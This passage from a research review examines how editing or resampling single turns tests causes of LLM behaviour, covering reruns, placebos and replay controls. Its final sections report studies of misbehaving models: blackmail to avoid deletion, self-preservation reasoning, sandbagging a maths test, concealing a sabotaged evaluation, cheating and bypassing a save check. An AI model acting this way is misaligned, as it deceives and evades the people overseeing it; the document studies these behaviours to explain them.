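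Most of the other reruns failed in a different way. Given three attempts from scratch, the systems completed 6.90% of the tasks they had originally failed. Luan and colleagues also tried two common repair techniques with the same number of attempts. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer worked for 4.29% of the tasks, and having a second agent criticise the answer worked for 3.73%. Both techniques seem to help when compared with the recorded failures, but starting again from scratch fixed more tasks.

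Successful runs were no more stable. Luan and colleagues took 54 runs that had succeeded and repeated each one three times. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. If they had tested an edit only on those runs, it would have appeared to cause failures about half the time even if it had no effect.

A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original problem. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023, but it could not extract the weather records from the web pages. In a rerun from scratch, it still lacked the records but answered 30% based on general historical patterns, which the benchmark marked as correct.

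Luan and colleagues then tested a more targeted repair. They replayed a run up to a step that looked suspicious, gave the system an instruction suited to the apparent problem, and let it continue. This repaired 20.15% of the failures in one attempt, compared with 3.73% when they intervened at a random step without that evidence. Luck cannot explain a gap that large, but the targeted version differed both in where it intervened and in what it told the system, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

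### Removing all of a model's earlier replies

Besides editing single replies, Li and colleagues studied the effect of removing the content of all the earlier replies. They used the 627 tasks from Laban and colleagues, which involve calling functions, writing Python code, querying databases, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model whose internal states they also measured. All five did worse when a task's details arrived one message at a time. On a scale of 0 to 1, the drop ranged from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

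To find out how far the models' own earlier replies affected these results, Li and colleagues replaced every assistant message before the last with "Acknowledged". They kept the recorded user messages and had the model write the final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.041. (Padding the replacements to match the length of the originals made almost no difference in a smaller test.)

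This comparison uses the recorded outcome as the control. Li and colleagues did not choose these conversations by how they had ended, so lucky and unlucky recordings should roughly balance, and regression to the mean is not a concern. A change in the hosted models between the recording and the rerun could still have affected the result.

The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Removing the earlier replies raised scores on function calls by 0.223 and lowered them on code by 0.133. Function-call scores rose for all five models, and code scores fell for four. Averaged over all tasks, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 and the other four models' scores rose. The tasks may differ because a draft program is worth keeping as the user adds requirements, whereas a function call made before the user has given all the details is likely to be wrong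 and to mislead the model later.

On the four families whose answers are either right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes after the edit (50.9%), and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures (14.7%). These percentages are affected by regression to the mean, since some conversations in both groups would have changed without any edit. The net change of 108 more successes in 1,924 conversations (5.6 percentage points) is more reliable.

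But luck does not explain all the rescued failures. Li and colleagues took 40 Qwen3-14B conversations that had gone badly and regenerated the final reply both with and without the model's earlier replies. Removing them raised the average score by 0.358 compared with the unedited replay. This is far more than 0.027 because conversations that went badly include many in which the model's earlier replies misled it. Comparing against an unedited replay corrects for bad luck in the final reply, but the 40 failed conversations are still not representative of all conversations.

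### Removing one reply at a time

The same researchers call the single-reply edits described earlier "Turn Surgery". They chose the 237 conversations because the model did badly in them. Each had about six replies to test, which gave 1,440 usable edits.

When each conversation counts equally, 57.6% of the edits left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. In total, 151 conversations (63.7%) had at least one helpful edit. Among the conversations with a right or wrong answer, 48.4% had at least one edit that turned the failure into a success. The effect of an edit had almost no correlation with the number of user messages between the edited reply and the end of the conversation (−0.005), and only a weak correlation with the reply's relative position (−0.139).

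The researchers measured the average gain of 0.148 in this test against the recorded outcomes, and their choice of conversations biases it upwards. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, every chosen conversation had scored 0, so no edit could lower the score. All the harmful edits must come from table descriptions and summaries, the two task families with graded scores.

The 63.7% figure has the same weakness as *CausalFlow*'s criterion, because it counts a conversation as a success if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each rerun had a 15% chance of a better score, six useless edits would produce at least one apparent improvement in 62% of conversations. The number of conversations with an apparently helpful edit is therefore not enough to show that any edit helped.

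An unedited replay can separate the effect of an edit from the effect of running the model again. Li and colleagues ran one for 219 edits in the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, generating one continuation from each edited reply and one from the original, so that both had the same chance of good or bad luck. The edits raised the score by 0.0847 on average, with an interval of 0.0270 to 0.1543. They improved it in 57 cases, made no difference in 127 and lowered it in 35. If the edits had no effect, improvements and losses would be about equally common, so the excess of 22 improvements is evidence of a real effect. But because the excess is only 22, many of the 57 improvements could be due to chance.

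| What the edit removed | Conversations | Compared with | Average change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier replies | 2,973, whatever their outcome | Recorded outcome | +0.027 (0.013 to 0.041) |
| All earlier replies | 40 that went badly, Qwen3-14B only | Unedited replay | +0.358 (0.215 to 0.510) |
| One earlier reply | 237 that went badly, five models | Recorded outcome | +0.148 (0.116 to 0.180) |
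| One earlier reply | 40 that went badly, Qwen3-14B only | Unedited replay | +0.0847 (0.0270 to 0.1543) |

The 0.148 and 0.0847 figures come from different sets of conversations, and the smaller set covers only one model and five of the six task families, so subtracting one from the other does not isolate the effect of rerunning the models. The controlled test supports the claim that single replies can matter in this setting, but these data are not enough to determine how much of the 0.148 would remain under the same control.

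Li and colleagues also checked whether individual effects were repeatable. They took 60 conversations, chose the edit with the largest effect in each, and ran it twice more at temperature 0. Only 43 of the 60 edits (71.7%) had the same effect (helpful, harmful or neutral) in all three runs. Choosing the largest effects favours edits whose first result was exaggerated by chance, so 71.7% may not apply to a typical edit, but it does apply to the edits a tester would be most likely to report. A single edited run is therefore not enough to support a claim about one particular turn, even at temperature 0.

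### Testing repairs against a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built an unedited replay into the scoring of a benchmark. A language-model agent does back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds, cancelling orders and correcting stock records. When the agent fails, a second model reads the whole run and proposes one different action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step and carries out the new action. The same agent then continues on its own, five times. For the placebo, the software restores the same state, repeats the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue five more times. If *t* is the chosen step, *a*′ the new action and *a* the original one, the score is

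causal repair = success rate after (*t*, *a*′) − success rate after (*t*, *a*).

Restoring the state is harder than resending a chat. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of phone apps. With the original settings, only 42 reruns reproduced the recorded text, database changes and test results. Also resetting the random-number generator before every step raised this to 68. In one case, the reruns passed all the checks under both procedures, but an identical request to send a password-reset code then produced different database entries. The generators had been at different points, and aligning them removed the difference.

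A tester who restores the edited and unedited runs in different ways could mistake a hidden difference between them for an effect of the edit. Canale and Soulis restore both runs with the same procedure, use only deterministic tools, and check that each restored observation matches the recording byte for byte.

They also screened out failures that were mostly bad luck. An agent had to fail a task in at least two of three attempts, which left 78 failed runs. They then replayed the original action five times at the first checkpoint, the step before the run's first irreversible action, and dropped every run that succeeded in more than one replay. The remaining 62 runs succeeded in an average of 3.5% of these replays.

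Requiring two failures out of three attempts does little to screen out chance failures when the agent is good. If an agent that completes a task 80% of the time happens to fail it once, it has a 36% chance of failing at least one of two further attempts. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which completed 92% of its tasks at the first attempt, only three failures passed this filter. On replay, those three runs succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time.

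The placebo was still necessary after the screening. When the software replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, far above the 3.5% at the first checkpoint. Starting later may preserve correct work that the agent would otherwise have to repeat, and some of the 62 failures may have been less persistent than five replays suggested. The difference between two sets of these random-step replays was −0.6 points, close to the expected zero.

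One failed run shows how much the starting point can matter. The agent had issued a customer's refunds for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models proposed a better email, and all five continuations from each one succeeded. The placebo at that step succeeded in one of five, so each of these models scored +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of its continuations succeeded, while the placebo at that step succeeded in three of five, so it scored −60. Five runs of each version are too few to judge a single failure reliably, so the benchmark averages over 62 failures.

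Grok 4.7 had the highest average, +51.3 points (interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. No difference between two models remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Subtracting the placebo can still change the order. Repairs from Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded slightly more often than those from Claude Opus 5.5 (47.7% against 45.5%), but after the subtraction Opus scored 42.9 and Fable 36.1, because Fable had chosen steps from which the agent recovered more often without help.

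Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors, which could replace one action before it took effect and did not know how the run would end. To check whether intervening did harm, they included 25 runs that nearly always succeeded on replay, and the supervisors changed the success rate on those by less than one point. On the failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 30.6 points as a supervisor, compared with 45.2 points when it had read the whole run and knew the run had failed.

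These results come from one simulated shop, and one small agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. They are good evidence that one well-chosen action can rescue many of these runs, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for other agents and tasks.

### A repair that works need not remove the cause

A new action can make a failed run succeed without undoing the mistake that caused the failure, just as a painkiller can stop a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either reading the policy at step 5 or issuing the correct amount at step 40 would fix the run. Their benchmark accepts both answers, which suits an operator who wants the task done, but someone studying why the agent failed would want to know that it had never read the policy.

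Late repairs are often possible. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step of every run, it scored +28.1 points, compared with +45.2 when it could choose the step. Yet the step that models most often named as decisive was the last one in only 21% of runs.

In the kettle conversation, the tester could leave the false deadline in place and add "Correction: returns are accepted within 30 days" to the second assistant message. If the refunds stopped, the correction would be a working repair, but the false deadline might not have caused the refunds. The model might approve almost any polite request until something reminds it of the rules. Neutralising the deadline message is a better test of the cause because it removes the false deadline without giving the model the correct one.

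## What else changes when one turn is edited

Changing one message in a conversation nearly always changes several things at once. If a tester cuts the false 60-day deadline out of the kettle conversation, the history also gets shorter, the later messages move up, and the customer's "Great" no longer follows any good news. If refunds then fall, any of these changes could be the reason. Premise 2 is that only the intended feature changed, and how close that is to being true depends on the kind of edit.

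### Five ways to edit the deadline message

| Edit | The assistant's first message becomes | What the comparison tests | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The message against no message | Length, position of later messages, order of speakers, coherence |
| Neutralisation | "Acknowledged" | The message's content against no content | Length and style; the customer's question goes unanswered |
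| Substitution of one value | "Returns are accepted within 30 days." | One deadline against another | How well the other messages fit |
| Rewriting | "I'm sorry, but you are too late to return it." | One whole message against another | Wording, tone, length and often some extra content |
| Resampling | Whatever the model writes this time | This message against the model's usual ones | Possibly everything, and differently in each run |

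Deletion is the crudest of these. Here it leaves two customer messages in a row, the second of which says "Great" in reply to a message that is no longer there. If the tester deletes that second message as well, the conversation no longer mentions that the kettle is unopened. Mahale avoids removing steps from an agent's run because doing so puts the system in situations it would not normally meet.

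Deleting a user's message can do even more damage, because people build on what they have already written. Tannenbaum looked for final messages that open like a continuation, compare or correct something, or leave out a requirement the user had given earlier. At least one of these signs appeared in 46.3% of the commercial conversations and 33.7% of the PRISM ones. The count covers only links between user messages, so it leaves out messages like "Great", which depend on the assistant's reply.

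Neutralisation keeps the order of speakers, but "Acknowledged" is a strange answer to a question about returns. Neutralisation also removes everything in the original message. In the kettle conversation, the message contained only the deadline, but if it had also included a request for a receipt, the tester could not tell which omission affected the model's behaviour.

The rewritten message in the table contains a refusal and implies a different deadline. If the model later refuses the refund, the cause may be its earlier refusal rather than the deadline. To measure the effect of wording alone, the tester can add a rewrite that keeps the deadline, such as "You have 60 days to return an item."

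When the tester resamples the message, the model might give the correct deadline, repeat the wrong one or ask for the order number. Resampling shows how much the outcome depends on the turn, but not which feature of the turn matters. Sorting the new messages by deadline helps only partly, because the ones that give 30 days may also be longer or more apologetic than the ones that give 60.

### Length

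Neutralisation usually makes the history much shorter, which might help a model regardless of what the missing text said. Li and colleagues tested this by repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. They chose 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and task, before seeing any results for the padded versions, and 264 gave usable results. The short replacements raised the average score by 0.069 (95% interval 0.024 to 0.115) and the padded ones by 0.068 (0.027 to 0.110). The improvement therefore doesn't depend on making the history shorter.

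Length could still have some effect. The interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −0.039 to 0.035, and those limits are about half the size of the improvement. Li and colleagues also counted words by splitting the text at spaces, whereas models process tokens. A line of code without spaces counts as one word however many tokens it contains. They found that Qwen3-14B's token counts differed substantially between histories matched in word count.

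Padding also makes the style worse, because repeating "Acknowledged" 40 times is odder than writing it once. For the kettle conversation, a better filler might be an ordinary sentence of the same length, such as "Our shop is open on Sundays." This doesn't answer the customer's question, but a shop assistant might write it.

### Changing one value

Changing 60 to 30 leaves the message's wording, length and position almost unchanged. The result still depends on the new value, because 30 also cues the correct rule.

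The tester can check whether that reminder matters by also trying deadlines of 50 and 40 days. Both are false, but a kettle bought 45 days ago qualifies only under the 50-day deadline. If the model approves the refund at 60 and 50 and refuses it at 40 and 30, it is probably applying whatever deadline is in the earlier message. If it refuses only at 30, the reminder of the correct rule is the more likely reason.

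Making such an edit by hand is easy, but a large experiment needs thousands of them and a way to check them. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, developed such checks for a different purpose. They turn ordinary test questions into conversations in which the user gives a wrong detail and later corrects it. A language model proposes the wrong detail, and a separate language-model check accepts it only if the new sentence is the original with one value replaced. The check rejects additions, such as changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends", and replacements whose length differs too much from the original. The instructions also rule out synonyms, because the new value must contradict the old one.

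Tack and colleagues forbid additions because a later correction would restore the number but leave the claim about friends in place. In a causal experiment, that claim would be a second change that might explain the result.

For some tests they also had a language model reword the user's messages to sound more natural, then checked that the numbers, names, quotations and other important details were still there. If any were missing, they had the model try again with stricter instructions, and if that failed too, they used the original wording.

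An edit can pass all these checks and still look wrong. In one of Tack and colleagues' example messages, the user says that a regular hexagon can be divided into eight equilateral triangles. Changing six to eight alters only one number, but six is correct, and a model that detects the error may respond to it. So the tester also has to check that the new value is plausible.

### Twin dialogues

Another approach is to keep the early message unchanged and edit a later instruction that decides whether it still applies. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) does this with artificial dialogues based on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and other services. The two dialogues in a pair are identical up to the last instruction, which determines which of two earlier values, such as two price ranges, the user now wants. The length, style and position of the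 earlier text therefore cannot explain a difference in the replies.

Dokme and Heck count a pair as correct only if the model picks the right value in both dialogues. Otherwise, a model that always picked the same value would be right half the time. Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model, picked the right value in 43.4% of individual dialogues but got both right in only 2.7% of pairs. The best of the eight models they tested, Llama-70B, got both right in 72.1% of pairs.

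Using another 214 pairs for each model, the researchers measured how much the models relied on the first value by blocking access to the place where it appeared. They scored a model's preference as the logarithm of the ratio of the first value's probability to the second's. Blocking lowered this score by an average of 14.66 when the first value still applied and 6.31 when the last instruction had replaced it. The models relied less on a value that had been replaced, but it still influenced them.

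Blocking a random stretch of text with the same number of tokens had almost no effect. Blocking another of the user's requirements had an effect in several models, because that requirement was also part of the request. Dokme and Heck therefore used only the random stretches to control for length. Similarly, in the kettle conversation, editing the promise of a full refund would be a poor control for editing the deadline, since the promise may well affect the decision too.

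To turn the kettle conversation into twins, the tester could keep the 60-day message and add a notice from the shop just before the final question. One notice would read "The 60-day limit replaced the 30-day limit" and the other "The 30-day limit replaced the 60-day limit". Both use the same words, and "So will you refund me?" makes sense after either. However, this pair tests whether the model acts on a notice about the deadline. A model could handle both notices correctly and still rely on the false deadline in the original conversation, where nobody withdrew it.

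### When the next message answers the old version

If the assistant had given 30 days, the real customer might have argued, asked for store credit or given up instead of writing "Great". Replaying the recorded messages leaves out these reactions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge for their own experiments. It therefore measures the edit's effect only in a conversation where the customer carries on as if nothing had changed.

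Mahale suggests measuring how serious this problem is with pin plausibility, the probability that the system would have produced the recorded later step after the edit. In his artificial four-step chain, the experimenter redraws the retrieval and keeps the tool call as recorded. The pin plausibility was 0.899 when the new retrieval was the same as the old one, but only 0.097 when it was different.

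Averaging the two cases hides this. The average was 0.483, and in theory it is always 0.5, however closely the tool call follows the retrieval. When Mahale raised the chance of copying from 0.9 to 0.99, the separate figures became 0.990 and 0.010, while the average hardly changed. He therefore recommends reporting the two cases separately. If the figure for changed steps is low, he treats the mediated effect as a range, because the direct effect used to calculate it depends on a continuation that would rarely happen.

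Mahale has not measured pin plausibility on a live model. In the kettle conversation, a tester who can see the model's token probabilities could compare how likely the model is to write "Unopened items get a full refund" after each deadline. The customer's messages have no such probabilities, so the tester could instead ask several people to write the customer's next message after the 30-day version and see whether any of them writes something like "Great".

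A simpler remedy is to cut "Great" from both versions. "It is unopened" fits either deadline, so the two histories again differ only in the number of days, although neither exactly matches the recording.

Correcting an earlier turn can also help a model in a way that has little to do with the corrected fact. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models call functions in human-written conversations. The researchers gave the model the correct history up to each function call, including the correct earlier calls, and asked it for the next one. Llama 3.1 405B seemed to do better in longer conversations, but the researchers say this may be an artefact, because the correct earlier turns can serve as worked examples. The evidence for the pattern is thin, since only 25 of the examples compared had more than ten user turns.

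The same could happen if the tester replaced the false deadline with "Returns are accepted within 30 days, so yours is too late." The model would see both the correct deadline and an example of the assistant applying a rule strictly. To estimate the effect of the example, the tester could keep the false deadline and add an earlier exchange in which the assistant correctly applies a different shop rule. If refunds fell in that version too, the correct deadline would not be the whole explanation.

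### Simulated users

The tester can have another language model play the customer instead of replaying the customer's messages. That model receives the customer's goal and the facts about the kettle, and responds to whatever the assistant writes. This removes the stale messages and lets the tester estimate the total effect of the edit.

A simulated customer makes its own mistakes. If it hears that the deadline is 30 days, it might invent a fault in the kettle, and the assistant might then approve the refund because of the fault. The approval rate would then depend partly on how often the simulator invents things. Alkhouli and colleagues decided against using a simulated user because its errors can obscure how well the tested model performs. They also decided against fixing all the user's messages in advance, which penalises a model that takes a different route to the same goal.

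Editing one turn also makes the two versions harder to compare turn by turn. Dokme and Heck built a program that corrects a model's database searches before they run, and tested it with simulated users. A corrected search returns different results, which can change what the user asks next, so the two conversations soon stop matching. Dokme and Heck could pair them only by the user's initial goal. With 1,000 goals for each of five models, the program raised the share of exactly correct searches from 31.8% to 62.1% and the share of completed tasks from 27.2% to 37.1%. These figures measure the effect of using the program for a whole conversation. To find out which parts of the program mattered, they compared versions of it on recorded conversations, where every version received the same turns.

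The simulator's style also had a small effect. When Dokme and Heck had GPT-4o mini reword the users' messages without changing the facts, the models' search accuracy without the program fell by 3.2 percentage points. The program's advantage in completed tasks stayed almost the same.

As a compromise, Tack and colleagues decide in advance what the user will reveal or correct in each turn, and can then have a language model word the message to suit the assistant's last reply. In the kettle conversation, the customer's second message would always say that the kettle is unopened, but it might begin with "Great" after the 60-day message and "Does it help that" after the 30-day one. Because the wording differs between the two versions, the tester would need several wordings of each. The customer also can't give up or ask for store credit, so the experiment still misses part of the total effect.

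### Using edits to explain misbehaviour

Researchers also use these edits to find out why a model has done something alarming. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a method in which investigators read the model's reasoning for possible explanations, then change the situation in ways that should affect the behaviour differently depending on which explanation is right. They cannot directly check a model's motives, so they look for several independent experiments that agree.

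The same group's *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one of them, Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people when faced with deletion. The prompt told the models to analyse what their situation implied for their ability to keep pursuing their goals. Removing this instruction cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%, so most of the blackmail in that scenario depended on the instruction. The instruction does not explain the remaining 18%.

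Another of the group's investigations varied the size of an edit. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, had to make a small change to a program, but a check blocked it from saving its work because the code already contained errors. In 13% of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. If it was avoiding effort, it should do this less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall steadily as the researchers removed errors. A steady fall is better evidence than a single comparison because an accidental side effect of the edit is less likely to produce it.

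Some of the group's edits had unintended effects. In one test, Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, but could cheat by opening the file that contained it. The researchers wanted to know whether the pressure of an assessment encouraged cheating, so they presented the task as a casual game instead. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. The model's reasoning showed that the casual version also made it look for a hidden trick, as if the task were a puzzle, and this probably encouraged cheating. The effect of assessment pressure may therefore be larger than the 20-point drop.

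An edit can also seem to have no effect because other reasons for the behaviour remain. While improving an email to investors, Kimi K2.5 discovered that the company's main client used the company's product to monitor and target a population. It warned the investors in 65% of runs. Changing the company's country from Myanmar to Sweden reduced this only to 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers removed the main ethical and legal concerns and a sign that the company was misleading investors, the same change of country reduced warnings from 19% to 3%.

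For DeepSeek R1, the group combined an edit with resampling. R1 found a note from an "earlier instance" of itself, which had made a test too easy so that nobody could properly assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer. R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which suggests that greater trust in its own note doesn't explain the difference.

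The researchers then kept the original note and intervened in R1's reasoning. Whenever R1 wrote a sentence that relied on who had written the note, they discarded the sentence and had R1 write another. Concealment fell to 33.0%. Both experiments suggest that R1 was partly trying to be consistent with its supposed earlier self, but concealment fell less in the second, so much of it remains unexplained.

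### The dispute over o3

The group's hardest case concerned sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model taking a maths test finds a document saying that if it scores above 50%, its developers will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Some models then give wrong answers on purpose. They may do this to avoid these consequences, or because they misread the document as an instruction to score low.

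The researchers first tried adding a sentence saying that they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability. R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs. It often mentioned the new sentence in its reasoning but still gave priority to the document, so the edit had not cleared up the confusion as intended.

They then edited the prompt more thoroughly in two ways. One edit removed the opening statement about seeing whether the model could be deployed, marked the consequences as a comment for developers, and made the document longer. The other moved the consequences into a list of past changes, with a note that they still applied but that the model was not supposed to see them. They did not tell the model to do its best in either version. Sandbagging largely disappeared in both R1 and OpenAI's o3, and the researchers concluded that confusion explained nearly all of it.

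A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected in the online comments. In that study, o3 had sandbagged when a high score would stop its deployment or make it lose knowledge, but not when the document described unrelated consequences. If o3 had misread the document as an instruction, it should have made the same mistake whatever the consequences were.

The group replied that the opening statement about deployment might have confused o3, since it conflicted with the document only when the consequences also concerned deployment. The objector then produced results for prompts without that statement. With many of these prompts, o3 still sandbagged to avoid losing deployment or knowledge, but not to avoid the unrelated consequences. The group accepted that this answered their point and said their original conclusion about o3 had been too strong.

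They still disagreed about what the two thorough edits had shown. The objector argued that some combination of edits can almost always make misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance is weak evidence that the model was confused. The group answered that they had designed the edits for R1 and applied them to o3 without adjustment, which makes it less likely that they found a working combination by chance.

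Even so, sandbagging could require both an unclear instruction and a consequence the model wants to avoid, in which case removing either would stop it. Changing only the consequences in the prompt is therefore the more informative test for o3, because the two explanations predict different results. The result supports the objector's claim that at least some of o3's sandbagging was an attempt to avoid the consequences, but it doesn't show how much.

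## Histories the model would not have produced

An edit can change only the intended feature and still create an off-distribution history, meaning one that the model would rarely or never produce by itself. If the kettle model sometimes gives the deadline as 60 days and sometimes as 30, changing one to the other produces an ordinary conversation. If the tester instead writes "Returns are accepted until the next full moon", the model may react to the strangeness of the message rather than to the deadline. Premise 3, that the model handles the edited history as it would a natural one, is hardest to defend for off-distribution histories.

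Messages kept from the recording can cause the same problem, which is what Mahale's pin plausibility is meant to detect.

### Overlap

Sometimes the tester can avoid editing the history. Suppose the model answers the customer's first question in 100 separate runs, and the answer is "60 days" in 70 runs and "30 days" in the other 30 runs. The tester lets every run continue and compares the approval rates of the two groups. The comparison is fair because only the sampler's random numbers determined which message each run got, as a coin toss assigns patients in a drug trial.

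He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, prove this for agents. Let *A* be the step under study and *Y* the outcome. For any action *a* that the agent sometimes takes after a given prefix,

E[*Y* | prefix, do(*A* = *a*)] = E[*Y* | prefix, *A* = *a*].

The left side is the average outcome when an experimenter forces the action, and the right side is the average over runs in which the agent chose it. The proof assumes that the log contains everything the agent read, that the sampler's random numbers are independent of everything else that affects the outcome, and that the same action always gets the same result from the environment. It also requires overlap, meaning the agent has some chance of taking action *a* after that prefix. Without overlap, the right side has no runs to average, however many logs are collected.

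He and colleagues studied agents that search a program's code for the files an engineer would need to change to fix a reported fault. To score a step, they replay the recorded run up to that step several times, let the agent continue, and average the outcomes. If *v*ₜ is the average after step *t*, the step's contribution is

Δₜ = *v*ₜ − *v*ₜ₋₁.

For example, if the agent goes on to find 50% of the files when it restarts just before a step and 75% when it restarts just after, the step contributed 25 percentage points.

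They check for overlap by grouping the agent's next actions across replays by tool and target, then calculating the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the replays. If the agent takes the same kind of action in every replay, *H* is 0. They then substitute a different action, carry it out for real, and let the agent continue from the result. The resulting estimate also assumes that the agent might have taken this action if its sampling had been somewhat more random.

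In three runs, the researchers found overlap at five of the ten points they checked. In a 29-step run, the replays all agreed at about a tenth of the way through, differed at around a third and at halfway, and agreed again at three quarters. A tester therefore has to check each turn separately. The check could also have missed alternatives, because it used only four to six replays per point. An action that the agent takes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of not appearing in five replays.

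Overlap makes a comparison valid, but the estimate can still be imprecise. He et al. estimated 190 step effects from 1,901 replayed continuations, and none remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Inserted and resampled sentences

Where overlap exists, the tester can either write a new message or wait for the model to write one. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in models' reasoning rather than in chat turns. It calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

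Their main scenario is a version of the blackmail test described earlier. A model plays Alex, a company's AI assistant, and learns from emails that it will be wiped at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers also used a scenario in which models reveal private information as whistleblowers. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that might deter it, such as one expressing doubt or an ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand, took them from another model's reasoning, or transplanted them from a different run of the same model. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning.

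The off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had larger effects, mostly in the intended direction, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar when the researchers inserted sentences at random positions instead of at the most influential ones.

They also classified the model's immediate reaction to each insertion, and repeated this on maths problems. In the remaining cases, not shown in the table, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

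| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect / plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect / plan changed | Maths: no effect / plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

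In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, so the model was not simply ignoring them. But the new plan was not always better. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model switched from reasoning about the executive's passcode to reasoning about how to exploit his affair. In maths, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest this is because corrections in maths depend less on context.

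The resampled sentences may have worked better because they were more relevant, not because the model had written them. In one example, the model had raised the possibility that the executive's lover had his passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." This objects to that idea, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could apply to any idea. Insertions written by an AI agent that could see the probability the model assigned to them also had less effect than resampled sentences, so choosing probable words is not enough to match the effect of resampling.

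Longer transplants can have a strong effect. Macar and colleagues gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, selected a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, supplied the first part of that reasoning, and let the model finish. The more reasoning they supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The supplied text came from a different prompt, but nothing in it was odd enough to make the model reject it immediately.

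### Content that comes back after removal

A model can also undo an edit by writing the removed idea again later. Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score. They remove a sentence, have the model continue from that point, and look for the most similar sentence in the new text. If that sentence is close enough to the one they removed, they remove it too and have the model continue again. The score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

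They applied this to the blackmail scenario using four reasoning models, with 20 chains of reasoning per model that had led to blackmail and 100 continuations for each sentence. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four rounds. The researchers then measured how much the outcome changed in continuations where the idea never came back:

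effect = *D*ₖₗ[P(outcome | idea never returns) ‖ P(outcome | sentence present)].

*D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For the removal of self-preservation sentences, it was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the executive to threaten exposure, were harder to remove and had larger effects. Inserting self-preservation sentences, instead of removing them, also hardly changed the blackmail rate.

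Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences are more likely to be rationalisations than causes of the blackmail, but they don't claim to have settled whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. The prompt still contained the emails about the wipe. It also contained the instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's goals, which Hopman and colleagues removed in their own experiment. The model could therefore respond to the threat without writing that it wanted to survive, so the result concerns only the effect of stating that motive.

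The measure is also biased, because it selects runs by what the model wrote after the edit. Suppose removing a survival sentence has no effect, and 50 of 100 continuations end in blackmail either way. The model mentions survival again in 40 of those 50, because it is justifying a threat, but in only 20 of the other 50. If the researcher keeps only the runs in which survival never comes up again, 10 end in blackmail and 30 don't, so the blackmail rate appears to have fallen from 50% to 25%.

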